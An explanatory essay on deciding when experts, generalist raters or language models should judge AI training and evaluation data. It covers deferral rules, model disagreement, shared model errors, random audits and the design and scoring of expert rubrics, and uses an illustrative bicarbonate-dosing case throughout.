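Many training sets hold 100,000 items or more. An expert who spent five minutes on each item would need over 8,000 hours to judge them all, so developers have to decide whether an expert, another rater or a machine should judge each item, a process they call routing.

A verdict is worth paying for only if it changes something. Its value is roughly

value = chance that it changes the decision × cost of the error avoided × number of later cases it governs

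The developer then compares this value with the cost of the expert's time. That time is wasted if any of the three factors is zero, which happens when the expert would only confirm the machine's verdict, when neither verdict could do harm, or when the developer will discard the item anyway.

Expert decisions differ most in how many later cases they affect. A clinician who picks the better of two bicarbonate answers settles one comparison among thousands, while one who decides whether 200 mEq counts as "about 150" settles that question for every response later graded on the criterion. The second decision is probably the better use of the clinician's time, even if it takes an hour.

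### A routing rule

Some changes make things worse, because experts sometimes overturn a correct verdict. Suppose the machine is wrong on an item with probability m and the expert with probability x. Counting both the errors the expert repairs and those the expert introduces, asking the expert lowers the chance of an error by m − x. If one error costs v, the verdict governs n cases and the expert's time costs c, the developer should ask the expert when

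(m − x) × v × n > c

Suppose a physician costs $150 an hour and needs five minutes per verdict, so c is $12.50, and a wrong training label does $50 of damage. If the verdict applies to only one item, the machine's chance of being wrong must exceed the physician's by more than 25 percentage points for the review to be worth its cost. If the verdict applies to 20 items, the gap only has to exceed 1.25 points.

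Nobody knows the exact dollar cost of a wrong label, but a developer with a fixed number of expert hours needs only relative costs. The developer can rank items by (m − x) × v × n per minute of expert time and work down the list until the hours run out. Estimating m and x is harder than estimating relative costs.

### Learning to defer

One approach, called learning to defer, is to train a system to estimate where the expert would do better and hand over those cases. It grew out of work dating back to 1970 on classifiers that may decline to answer. If the penalty is c for declining and 1 for a wrong answer, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. That rule doesn't account for how good the expert is.

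Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, took the expert's mistakes into account. They measured the share of all cases that end in an error, whoever made the decision. That share is lowest when the system hands over a case if

P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right)

This routing rule assumes that all errors are equally harmful, each verdict applies to only one item, and the expert's time is free. If each query has a cost, the expert's advantage must exceed that cost.

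The result can differ from that of a simple confidence threshold. If the machine's confidence is 60% and the expert would be right 55% of the time, the machine should keep the case. If the machine's confidence is 90% and the expert would be right 99% of the time, the expert should get the case, provided that the gain of nine percentage points in accuracy is worth the query.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the machine's list of possible answers. For each training case, training raises the score of the correct answer, and also the score of "defer" if the expert got that case right. Because the machine learns to answer and to defer at the same time, it can specialise in cases that the expert handles badly.

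*Who Should Predict?* (2023) points out that this training needs both the expert's answer and the true label for every case, which makes the data expensive. But in AI training, the expert's verdict is often the reference label. The expert then counts as always right, and the rule reduces to sending the expert the cases that the machine is most likely to get wrong. Estimating the expert's error rate requires cases with a known outcome or an adjudicated label.

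That error rate also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A system trained on the early readings would send them too many cases in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that also uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers, and it consistently did better than one that ignored time. The experts in these tests were simulated, although some followed the accuracy curves of real annotators. In practice, the system can learn whether an expert was right only on cases that it sent to the expert and that someone later verified.

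### Uncertainty and disagreement

Most developers have too few expert verdicts to train a deferral system, so they look for signs of possible model error that are easier to get. The easiest is the model's own stated confidence, but it can be almost useless. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) reports a test in which an OpenAI model predicted the rolls of 500 weighted dice from written descriptions. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description revealed nothing, and close to 0 when it revealed only that the die was weighted. The predictions were about equally far off in both cases. Sending the least confident predictions for labelling did no better than choosing at random.

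A developer can also ask the model the same question many times and see whether the answer changes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of these sets, and that answer was wrong in 48% of the sets where it did so. Newer models get far more of these questions right, so the 48% doesn't apply to them, but a model that repeats itself may be repeating a misconception.

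Disagreement between models gives different information from a single model's uncertainty. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011; first published 1999) explains why with the example of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A model that has learned this rate will always predict heads and be wrong on 45% of flips. It is very uncertain about each flip, but more labels won't help. For another coin, several models fitted to the same limited data in slightly different ways might estimate the chance of heads at anywhere from 45% to 55%. Some would then predict heads and others tails, and more flips would settle which is right. Disagreement therefore points to cases where a label could supply knowledge the models lack.

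They measure disagreement by normalised vote entropy. If n models vote and a share p of them choose a given label, then

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

where the sum runs over the labels that received votes. D is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label. Suppose six models label a remark by a mathematics tutor. Three call it a hint, two call it a request for a correction and one calls it a restatement. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the sum is 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459. Dividing by log₂ 6, or 2.585, gives D = 0.56. A 5–1 split gives 0.25 and a 3–3 split gives 0.39.

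When there are fewer labels than models, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan divide by the logarithm of the number of labels instead. On a pass-or-fail question, a 3–3 split then scores 1 instead of 0.39. Both versions rank the items in the same order, but a developer who sends an expert every item above a fixed score will send very different numbers of items depending on the version.

Their models were variants fitted to the same data, whereas developers now usually compare separate language models. These may disagree on an item because experts also disagree about it, in which case one more expert's verdict adds little. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, for example, specialists often disagreed about the texts on which the models had disagreed.

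Lail tried to separate a judge's uncertainty that more labels would reduce from real disagreement among people. The method treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels, adds the labels already collected, and estimates how much one more label would reduce the uncertainty. In a test on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, it chose a tenth of the pairs for more labels. This removed 15.0 units of error, while ranking by total uncertainty removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from the result of Lail's method. A developer can start with that simpler rule and send experts the kinds of case they have judged least often.

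### How two experts improved a codebook

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* used disagreement to improve a set of written rules, so each expert verdict could influence thousands of later labels. Two education researchers with doctorates and long experience of teaching mathematics were studying how tutors help school pupils. Their codebook had 30 labels for a tutor's remark, including ones for giving a hint, praising effort and making none of the listed moves.

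The experts finished a first version of the codebook in January 2026. Each week for the next six months, they labelled new remarks separately, discussed their differences and revised the codebook. This produced a final version and 4,032 agreed labels, which became the test set. To score a codebook, the researchers had six language models from different companies apply it to the test remarks, combined the models' labels in eight ways and averaged the resulting accuracies.

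The same six models had also used the first codebook to label 6,595 other remarks. The researchers used the remarks on which the models disagreed to test three ways of using expert time. First, the experts edited codebook changes that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed. They then answered its questions about unclear rules. Finally, without seeing the models' answers, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and wrote a reason for each label. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook from these labels and reasons. The table gives the best version for each method.

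| How the codebook was made | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' first version | Starting point | 53.4% |
| Model revised it alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's revisions | 53 minutes | 53.7% |
| Experts answered the model's questions | 3.0 hours | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained disputed remarks | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts revised it over six months | About 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

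The two experts' labels and explanations raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points over the first version. On the test set alone, that is about 460 more correct labels for under six hours of the experts' work, and the number would grow with every further transcript. Performance improved most on the ten labels on which the models had disagreed most.

Editing probably failed because it began with the model's guess. When a remark falls between two labels, the model can only guess which one the experts would choose, and it can propose a rule that sounds right but puts the boundary between the labels in the wrong place. An expert who labels the remark directly has to decide where that boundary is. But editing also took less than a third of the time, so the comparison doesn't show what three hours of editing would have achieved.

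The experiment has other limits. Both experts used the methods in the same order, with labelling last, so they may have benefited from practice. They had also already spent about 300 hours each on the project, so the results don't show that three hours could replace six months. The same two experts produced the test labels, and the experiment included no other experts or projects.

The researchers also did not test randomly chosen remarks. If experts had labelled and explained 120 random remarks, the codebook might have improved almost as much, which would mean that the written reasons contributed more than selecting remarks by disagreement. The accuracy figures do suggest that cases with more disagreement are harder. On a separate set of 825 remarks, three models' majority label was generally less accurate the more the models disagreed.

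The six-month codebook may have been at a disadvantage because the experts wrote it partly for themselves, while a model wrote the others for models to use. A fairer comparison would have had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the rules from the experts' six months of labels. Even the best codebook left more than a third of the remarks mislabeled.

### Dividing preference pairs between people and AI

Developers can route comparisons between two outputs in a similar way, letting a model make the easy choices and saving the rest for people. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public sets of human preferences, one with 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies and one with 93,000 pairs of summaries.

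GPT-4o first labelled every pair in a random quarter of each set. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels, then measured the margin by which it scored GPT-4o's preferred output above the other. A large margin meant the label fitted the pattern in the other labels, while a strongly negative one meant the label was probably wrong, so they reversed it without human review. People labelled the doubtful pairs with the next-lowest margins. Each new round of training left out the most doubtful machine labels and counted every human label several times, usually four.

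With human labels for 6% of the full set, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on chatbot replies, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%. On summaries, it reached 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the set, compared with 78.8%. These gains were 15.9 times as large for replies and 5.3 times as large for summaries as those from the same number of randomly chosen labels.

These savings depend on unusual conditions. The experiment took its "human" labels from public datasets instead of collecting new ones. Xu and colleagues considered many of those labels mistaken, so they trained a reward model on the originals, reversed every label that it contradicted (25% for the replies and 20% for the summaries), and treated the result as the truth. Labels changed to match one reward model are easier for another to learn, and the simulated annotators made no mistakes on difficult pairs.

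The comparison with random choice also overstates the benefit of choosing the right pairs. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues used the targeted pairs without repeating the human labels or leaving out doubtful machine labels. After five rounds, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points on replies and 1.3 on summaries, compared with 12.7 and 9.0 for the full method. They describe the random baseline as simply mixing human labels with GPT-4o's, so much of the full method's advantage over it may come from how the labels were used.

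Reducing the number of labels people provide may not reduce their hours by the same proportion. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, people verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, and tens of millions were processed automatically. Each pair took a person between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. If the pairs sent to people take three times as long as average, labeling 6% of the pairs takes 18% of the time needed to label them all by hand. These annotators were not judging treatment plans, so these figures are a poor guide to what a physician's judgments would cost.

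A model can look for evidence before it sends a case to an expert. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an LLM judge that is uncertain about a factual answer searches the web and judges again. It sends the answer to a person only if it is still uncertain. This approach would also suit the bicarbonate question, which a medical reference work can probably settle.

### Errors that models share

All these methods miss errors that the models make together and with confidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the loss. If two models judge the same claims, the share of the better model's errors that disagreement exposes is

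share exposed = 1 − (rate of shared errors / error rate of the better model)

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, and disagreement exposes 90% of the better model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested open models and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between errors in the models' answers. At that correlation, both models would accept about 2.1% of false claims, and disagreement would expose only 57% of the better model's errors.

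Adding more models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 sentence pairs but provided only about as much information as two independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 pairs, but 9.1% of those verdicts differed from the majority view of 100 people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

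How often models share errors depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a whole panel of models almost never gave the same wrong answer to a competition mathematics problem, but did so on 3.0% of GPQA questions. When models confer, late agreement can also be less reliable than immediate agreement. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), medical answers were wrong 13.4% of the time when models agreed immediately and 58.2% of the time when they agreed only in the fourth round. A developer who lets models confer should therefore record their first answers and treat late agreement as a reason to ask an expert.

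Software can detect some shared errors even when no one knows the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models accept both claims, they share an error. But models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one pass this check. To find those errors, a person has to look at items that nobody has flagged.

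### Spending 200 reviews

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled items, 500 of them wrong, and an expert has time to review 200. If the developer chooses the items at random, the expert will find about 10 errors. Now suppose the developer flags the 800 items on which models disagree, and 30% of those are wrong. If the expert reviews 200 of the flagged items, chosen at random, they will find about 60 errors, six times as many in the same time.

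The flagged items contain 240 errors, which leaves 260 among the other 9,200. The expert can't correct those 260 without seeing them. The developer doesn't know how many errors were missed, because a review of only the flagged items gives the same results whether the rest contain 20 errors or 2,000.

Some reviews therefore have to go to randomly chosen unflagged items. If the developer reserves 40 for this purpose, the expert will find about 48 errors in the other 160 reviews and about one in the random checks. That is about 11 fewer than if all 200 reviews went to flagged items. The random checks are valuable because they give the developer evidence about whether to accept a much larger set of 9,200 labels.

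Forty checks are still a weak test. If a share r of the unflagged items is wrong, the chance that 40 random checks find no error is (1 − r)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072

Finding no errors in 40 checks is therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an error rate of about 7%, or more than 660 wrong labels. In this example the true rate is 2.8%, and 40 checks would miss every error about 32% of the time. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean checks. The developer needs 99 clean checks to rule out a rate above 3%, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%.

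A developer who labels data in batches can reach these numbers gradually. Five batches with 40 clean checks each give 200, which lowers the limit to about 1.5%, as long as the models, the instructions and the kind of item stay the same. If any of these changes, the count should start again. Items where an error would do serious harm should have their own random sample, because the overall error rate can be low even when the rate among, say, questions about children's doses is high.

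The random checks also let the developer estimate the total number of errors. If the expert finds 48 errors in 160 flagged items and 1 in 40 unflagged ones, the estimates are 240 errors among all flagged items and 230 among the rest. Pooling the 200 reviews would give an error rate of 24.5%, about five times the rate implied by those estimates, because flagged items are overrepresented. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) likewise recommends a carefully designed human sample over a convenience sample, with machine ratings as additional data.

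The expert cannot review the other 640 flagged items, which still contain about 192 errors. If they are training data, the developer can drop them, but this also loses about 448 correct labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) built a training set for grammar correction and dropped the pairs on which three LLM judges split. In a check of 100 pairs, where there was a human consensus, the judges' choice matched it on 77.4% of the pairs where the judges were unanimous and 57.9% of those where they split. Dropping split pairs raises the average quality of the labels, but it also removes the difficult cases from which a model might learn most, and in a test set it makes the test easier.

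Before dropping anything, the developer should ask the expert why the 48 flagged labels were wrong. If 30 of them came from one unclear rule, the expert can rewrite that rule and the models can relabel the remaining items. The expert should then judge a new random sample of the relabelled items, because a mistake in the new rule would affect all of them.

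## Splitting an expert's judgment into parts that can be checked

Even when an expert sees the right cases, nobody else can check their judgment if they pass on only a score. Suppose a clinician instead records that the answer recommends 780 mEq, that the dose should be about 150 mEq, and that this error outweighs everything else in the answer. A generalist rater can confirm the first statement by reading the answer, so a second clinician has to consider only the other two.

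### What makes a part auditable

A part of a judgment is auditable if someone other than its author can tell whether it is right without redoing the rest. A record for one part of the bicarbonate judgment might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| One question | Does the answer recommend 100–200 mEq over the first four hours? |
| Observable answer | No |
| Evidence | The sentence in the answer that recommends 780 mEq |
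| Reason | Correcting the whole deficit quickly can harm the patient |
| Author | The clinician who wrote the question, and the rater or model that answered it |
| Version | Second version: a range replaced "about 150 mEq" |

If one question asks whether a dose is both safe and well explained, a "no" doesn't show which part failed. Recording the evidence for each verdict lets a reviewer check it in seconds, and recording the reason for each question lets another expert challenge the question itself. If the question's author and version are recorded too, reviewers know whom to ask and which earlier verdicts a change affects.

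Several published rubrics follow parts of this pattern. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning from the data company Scale AI, required each criterion to cover exactly one aspect and contain everything a grader needs. Most readers also had to be able to agree on whether a response met the criterion. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a similar test from Nvidia, required experts to justify every criterion in writing. *EvidenceAgentBench*, which tests how well AI agents summarise medical evidence, stores every score with the versions of the rubric, the LLM judge's prompt and the scoring software used to produce it.

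### Criteria, claims and steps

A rubric splits a judgment into separate criteria. It can catch an omission, such as a missing warning, because the expert has written down what a good answer needs. It misses errors the expert did not foresee, such as a wrong potassium dose the model adds unprompted.

A grader can catch that error by splitting the answer into single claims and looking for evidence for each. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are correct. To catch omissions, the grader can also measure recall, the share of a reference answer's claims that appear in the new answer. If an answer makes ten claims, nine of them correct, and includes four of the reference answer's eight claims, its precision is 90% and its recall is 50%. Neither figure shows whether the false claim was the dose or a minor detail.

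Splitting by step means grading each step of the model's reasoning separately. If a model applies the bicarbonate formula correctly, multiplies correctly and then concludes that the patient should receive the whole amount, a grader can mark the first two steps right and the third wrong. Grading by step also catches right answers reached through faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

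*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best-known early example of this approach, called process supervision. People judged individual steps in a model's solutions to math problems, and the researchers trained a reward model on those judgments. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues class the method as holistic, because people gave each step one overall verdict instead of judging it against several written criteria.

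The cost of labels limited process supervision, because a solution with 15 steps needs up to 15 labels, while software can often check the final answer for almost nothing. Some newer methods that Chen and colleagues describe combine the two approaches by giving the grader written criteria for the steps.

### Turning verdicts into a score

To turn the verdicts on a rubric into a score, Akyürek and colleagues follow HealthBench's method. Criterion i has a weight wᵢ, which is negative for a penalty. Iᵢ is 1 if the criterion describes the response and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

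score = Σ wᵢIᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose an answer to the bicarbonate question calculates the full deficit, warns that rapid correction can be harmful and advises another blood test, but still recommends giving all 780 mEq in four hours. The weights below are illustrative and follow PRBench's scale, which runs from 10 for the most important criteria to −10 for the worst errors.

| Criterion | Weight | Describes the answer? | Points |
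|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends 100–200 mEq over the first four hours | 8 | No | 0 |
| Warns that correcting the whole deficit quickly can harm the patient | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Calculates the full deficit as 780 mEq | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Advises another blood test before giving more | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Penalty: recommends giving the whole deficit within four hours | −10 | Yes | −10 |

The points add up to 2 and the positive weights to 20, so the score is 0.10. Without the penalty it would be 0.60.

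The wording of the penalty also affects the score. If the expert rewrites it as "avoids recommending the whole deficit within four hours", with a weight of +10, the positive weights add up to 30. The same answer then scores 12/30, or 0.40. A blank page would score 10/30, or 0.33, because it also avoids recommending the whole deficit.

*EvidenceAgentBench* checks for this kind of fault by sending every criterion to the LLM judge with an empty answer, which should meet none of them. In the first run, on 14 of 30 questions, the judge applied the penalty for refusing to answer because it treated the empty answer as a refusal. Once the penalty required an explicit refusal, all 745 criteria passed the check.

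A penalty can also push a score below zero. An answer that only recommended the full 780 mEq dose, without showing the calculation, would score −0.50. *EvidenceAgentBench* raises each negative score to zero, while Akyürek and colleagues do this only to a model's average score. Under their rule, a score of −0.50 on one answer cancels a score of 0.50 on another.

### Using the score as a reward

Gunjal and colleagues trained models on such scores in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They point out that the automatic checks used in mathematics are equivalent to a rubric with one criterion of weight 1. Adding criteria extends the method to questions without a single right answer.

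They compared two ways of computing the reward. The explicit version takes a weighted sum of separate verdicts. In the implicit version, the LLM judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall, with a HealthBench score up to a relative 31% higher than after training on ratings made without a rubric. But it produces no separate verdicts to audit, so a developer who uses it can't trace a bad reward to its cause.

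The range of criteria seemed to matter more than their importance labels. In one comparison, a model trained on full rubrics scored 37.2% on HealthBench questions, and one trained only on the essential criteria scored 34.9%. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional didn't lower the score, which was 38.8%. Language models wrote these rubrics, so the result doesn't show that weights set by an expert could also be dropped.

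### Tracing a wrong score to its cause

Suppose the dangerous bicarbonate answer receives 0.50 or 0.60 instead of 0.10. An auditor can find the cause from the record:

| Cause | What the record shows | Score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | No criterion covers giving the whole deficit | 0.60 | An expert adds the penalty, and a grader applies it to every stored answer |
| Bad weight | The penalty applies, but its weight is −2 | 0.50 | An expert changes the weight, and software recalculates the scores |
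| Misapplied criterion | The penalty has the right weight, but the judge did not apply it | 0.60 | The auditor corrects the verdict and checks the judge's other verdicts on this criterion |

A missing criterion and a misapplied one produce the same score here, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which is at fault. To save expert time, a generalist can first check the verdict on each criterion against the text. If the verdicts are all correct, an expert should look for something important that no criterion covers, and then consider the weights.

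The bicarbonate rubric that Gunjal and colleagues published has a fault of this kind. Their explicit method gives points for avoiding a pitfall, but this pitfall item describes the failure itself. A judge that took the item literally would add 0.17 to an answer's score for leaving out the warning.

Separate verdicts also showed where two LLM judges disagreed in *EvidenceAgentBench*. On one set of 169 answers, they agreed on 90% of 1,772 decisions, but one judge penalised irrelevant sources in 43% of the answers and the other in 1%. Leaving out that penalty raised agreement to 93%. The judges differed over whether a relevant but indirect source counts as irrelevant, which is for the rubric's owner to decide. Overall marks alone would have shown only that one judge was stricter.

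A developer can also use routing to choose which verdicts an expert audits. *NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancer of the upper throat, built a physician audit of 811 verdicts from 48 responses. The audit favoured criteria that LLM judges disagreed on, large score differences and patient safety issues. It also included control cases that the researchers expected to score clearly high or low.

### How experts have written rubrics

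HealthBench, the largest of these efforts, took 11 months. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), its 262 physicians had worked in 60 countries between them, and its conversations cover seven themes, such as emergency referrals and responding under uncertainty. The physicians wrote about ten criteria per conversation, each in one of five areas: accuracy, completeness, communication, instruction following and awareness of context.

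Physicians also tested a few criteria by applying them. The 60,896 verdicts that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed cover only 34 criteria, each general enough to apply to many conversations, so they provide little evidence about the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. Splitting a judgment into criteria makes disagreement easier to locate but doesn't remove it. Even on these 34, disagreement ranged from 19% of cases for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for those about asking for missing context.

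For *PRBench*, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers held law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. Before giving a criterion a numerical weight, its author chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", which made the weights more consistent. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and software checked that the criteria followed the rules.

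Other experts then judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well constructed, and approved 93.9% of the criteria. But when two experts used the criteria to assess responses on 101 tasks, the kappa for their agreement was only 0.59. Experts can approve a criterion and still interpret it differently when they use it, so a developer needs to test both whether experts approve the criteria and whether they agree when applying them.

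*ProfBench* used 38 experts in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Wang and colleagues barred them from using language models at any stage, so the criteria reflect what the experts considered important. Each task took 10 to 20 hours, which included writing the question and 15 to 60 criteria and scoring three responses. Across 80 tasks, that comes to roughly 20 to 40 minutes per criterion.

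Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, so even a specialist's first draft needs a second reader. The finished criteria gave consistent results, with agreement of 0.91 on a kappa-like scale when two more experts in the same field rechecked 1,127 verdicts.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test, asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine learning papers. Grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours, so the researchers divided each paper's results into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements, until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each of the smallest ones in under 15 minutes. This produced 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, which covered whether the agent had written the right code, whether the code ran and whether its results matched the paper's.

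Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, so the effect of one requirement depends on every weight above it. Two engineers drafted each tree, and one of the paper's authors checked it and clarified what the paper had left vague. The author, whose time was scarce, mostly corrected a draft instead of writing hundreds of requirements, although each tree still took many tens of hours in total.

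Arranging grading criteria in a tree can give each one a weight that nobody chose. *RubricsTree* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google system for grading health advice, splits the weight of each branch equally among the items directly under it. If a tree has three main branches, a criterion that shares its branch with one other counts for 1/6 of the score, while one that shares its branch with 19 others counts for 1/60. An expert who moves a safety criterion from the smaller branch to the larger one therefore cuts its weight to about a tenth of what it was.

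### Which parts need the expert

Only a clinician can decide that the bicarbonate rubric needs a criterion about partial correction, that a full dose should get the largest penalty, or that some patients need more than the usual range. Once the clinician has decided, a generalist rater can check whether the answer states a dose between 100 and 200 mEq, and software can add up the points.

The wording of a criterion determines how much of the grading non-experts can do. A clinician has to judge every answer against "recommends a safe dose", but other raters can check for "recommends 100–200 mEq over the first four hours" and need a clinician only to write or revise the criterion. The narrower criterion can fail a good answer to an unusual case, so raters need a way to refer such answers to the clinician.

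Some checks should go to software even when a language model could do them. In a pilot of *EvidenceAgentBench*, the LLM judge wrongly flagged some answers for citing sources the agent had not retrieved, and missed other answers that did cite such sources. The author replaced the judge on this criterion with a program that compares the cited sources with the retrieved ones.

Physicians reviewing the benchmark make only the decisions that need their knowledge. The benchmark's author, a computer engineer, drafted rubrics for 65 questions from recent Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments. Physicians mark each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". They review the five criteria shared by all the questions only once. If a physician leaves a comment instead of new wording, the author drafts the change and the physician confirms it.

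This form protects the physician's judgment in several ways. Physicians can mark a doubtful criterion "Unsure" so that it doesn't pass as approved. They work independently and settle their differences in writing, and a log records every decision. Each question also has a suggested extra criterion specific to that case, which counts only if a physician confirms it.

The form is still only a design. In the version of 27 November 2026, the physician review was under way and none of its decisions had affected the rubrics, so all the published scores rest on the author's draft rubrics. One open question is whether an answer should lose a point for stating plainly that a treatment makes "little or no difference" when the evidence is weak. Answers lost this point more often than any other point for wording, so the physicians' decision could noticeably change the scores.

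### Criteria drift

Experts can't foresee every way an answer may go wrong. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine software practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria for a model's outputs and turns them into automatic checks. In the standard task, a model had to pick out up to three well-known people, places or other entities from each tweet and describe them. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, which helped the tool choose between possible checks.

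Many participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of error, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another hadn't considered whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike" until they saw the outputs.

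The participants had to grade outputs to discover the criteria they needed for grading. Two graded five to ten outputs before choosing any criteria, and both found this useful. Another, who had started with criteria, said everyone should look at 20 examples first.

The study was small, and its participants were developers who spent at most 40 minutes on a simple task. A clinician with 20 years of practice may start with more settled standards, but will not have learned from that practice how a language model fails, for example by giving the right warning and then recommending the dangerous dose anyway. Shankar and colleagues also point to research on teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as they discover their students' common mistakes.

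Experts should therefore see real outputs before they finalize a rubric. *ProfBench* used the reverse order, with reviewers approving the criteria before the experts scored any responses. That order can keep the criteria from drifting toward a lower standard as experts read outputs. A physician who reads ten answers that all omit the follow-up blood test may stop expecting it, much as the two participants relaxed their rule to fit the model's outputs.

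A developer can guard against both problems by asking the expert to write down the essential points first, then grade about 20 varied outputs and revise the list. The expert should give a reason for every change. Finding an error they had not thought of is a good reason to add a criterion, but they should not drop one just because the models never do what it describes. Once the rubric is final, someone has to grade the early outputs again, because the first verdicts followed a different standard. A new model may fail in new ways, so the expert should repeat the exercise on a few of its outputs.

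### Making criteria reusable

Writing ten criteria for every question is too expensive for a large training set. Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (*Health-SCORE*, 2026) tried to reuse the criteria that physicians had already written for HealthBench. They took the criteria for tasks involving health data, such as writing up a patient's notes, and used software to group those with similar meanings. For example, a criterion that forbids inventing a laboratory result and one that requires accurate patient details both require the model to stay faithful to the information it received.

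Domain experts then corrected the groups, removed outliers and settled on 29 general criteria. Two experts reviewed 500 assignments of specific criteria to groups, a tenth of the total, and reported 95% agreement. The experts' work took several weeks, compared with 11 months for HealthBench, but the method depends on HealthBench's criteria already existing.

For each new question, a language model selects the relevant general criteria, about 11 on average. An LLM judge then gives +1 for each good feature and −1 for each bad one, and the average is the reward. Yang and colleagues scored the trained models on the physicians' original, case-specific rubrics to avoid testing the method against its own criteria.

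On held-out health data tasks, a small model trained this way scored 0.345. The same model scored 0.321 when a language model wrote a new rubric for each question, and 0.278 when the only criterion was to follow the user's instructions. Results were close to those from training on the physicians' case-specific criteria. Using all 29 criteria on every question, instead of selecting the relevant ones, reduced the small model's score to 0.051.

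In one example, a user asked for a structured note about a child with an ear infection. The original model added examination findings the user had never mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum. The trained model reported only what the user had provided. A general rule against inventing clinical information works well here because a judge can compare the note with the request without knowing much medicine.

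Other general criteria require the grader to have expertise. One penalises "unsafe, conflicting or potentially harmful advice", but applying it to the bicarbonate answer requires knowing that 780 mEq is dangerous, which the case-specific criterion included. Some of the 29 also combine several requirements. One requires the response to be entirely correct and complete enough to be useful and safe, so a failure doesn't show which requirement the response missed.

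Equal weights are also a problem because they let formatting offset harm. When the user asks for a structured note, a response that loses one point for harmful advice can regain it by meeting a criterion about headings and bullet points. A developer could keep the general criteria for common requirements such as faithfulness and clear formatting, and pay a clinician to add one or two weighted, case-specific criteria where a wrong dose or a missed emergency could do serious harm.

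## What is lost when judgment is split into criteria

Scoring an answer with a rubric treats its quality as the sum of parts that someone can name in advance. This fails if the rubric leaves out something that matters, or if quality depends on how the parts combine. For example, a legal memo can cover every required point and still give the client no usable advice.

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, gives an example where adding up the points for each question doesn't produce a fair grade. In an exam case, the answer to question A, worth four points, decides whether question B, worth six, arises. A candidate who defensibly answers no to A never reaches B. Grading that candidate out of ten penalises a sound solution, but grading out of four gives full marks for less work, so the examiner has to decide what the shorter answer is worth as a whole.

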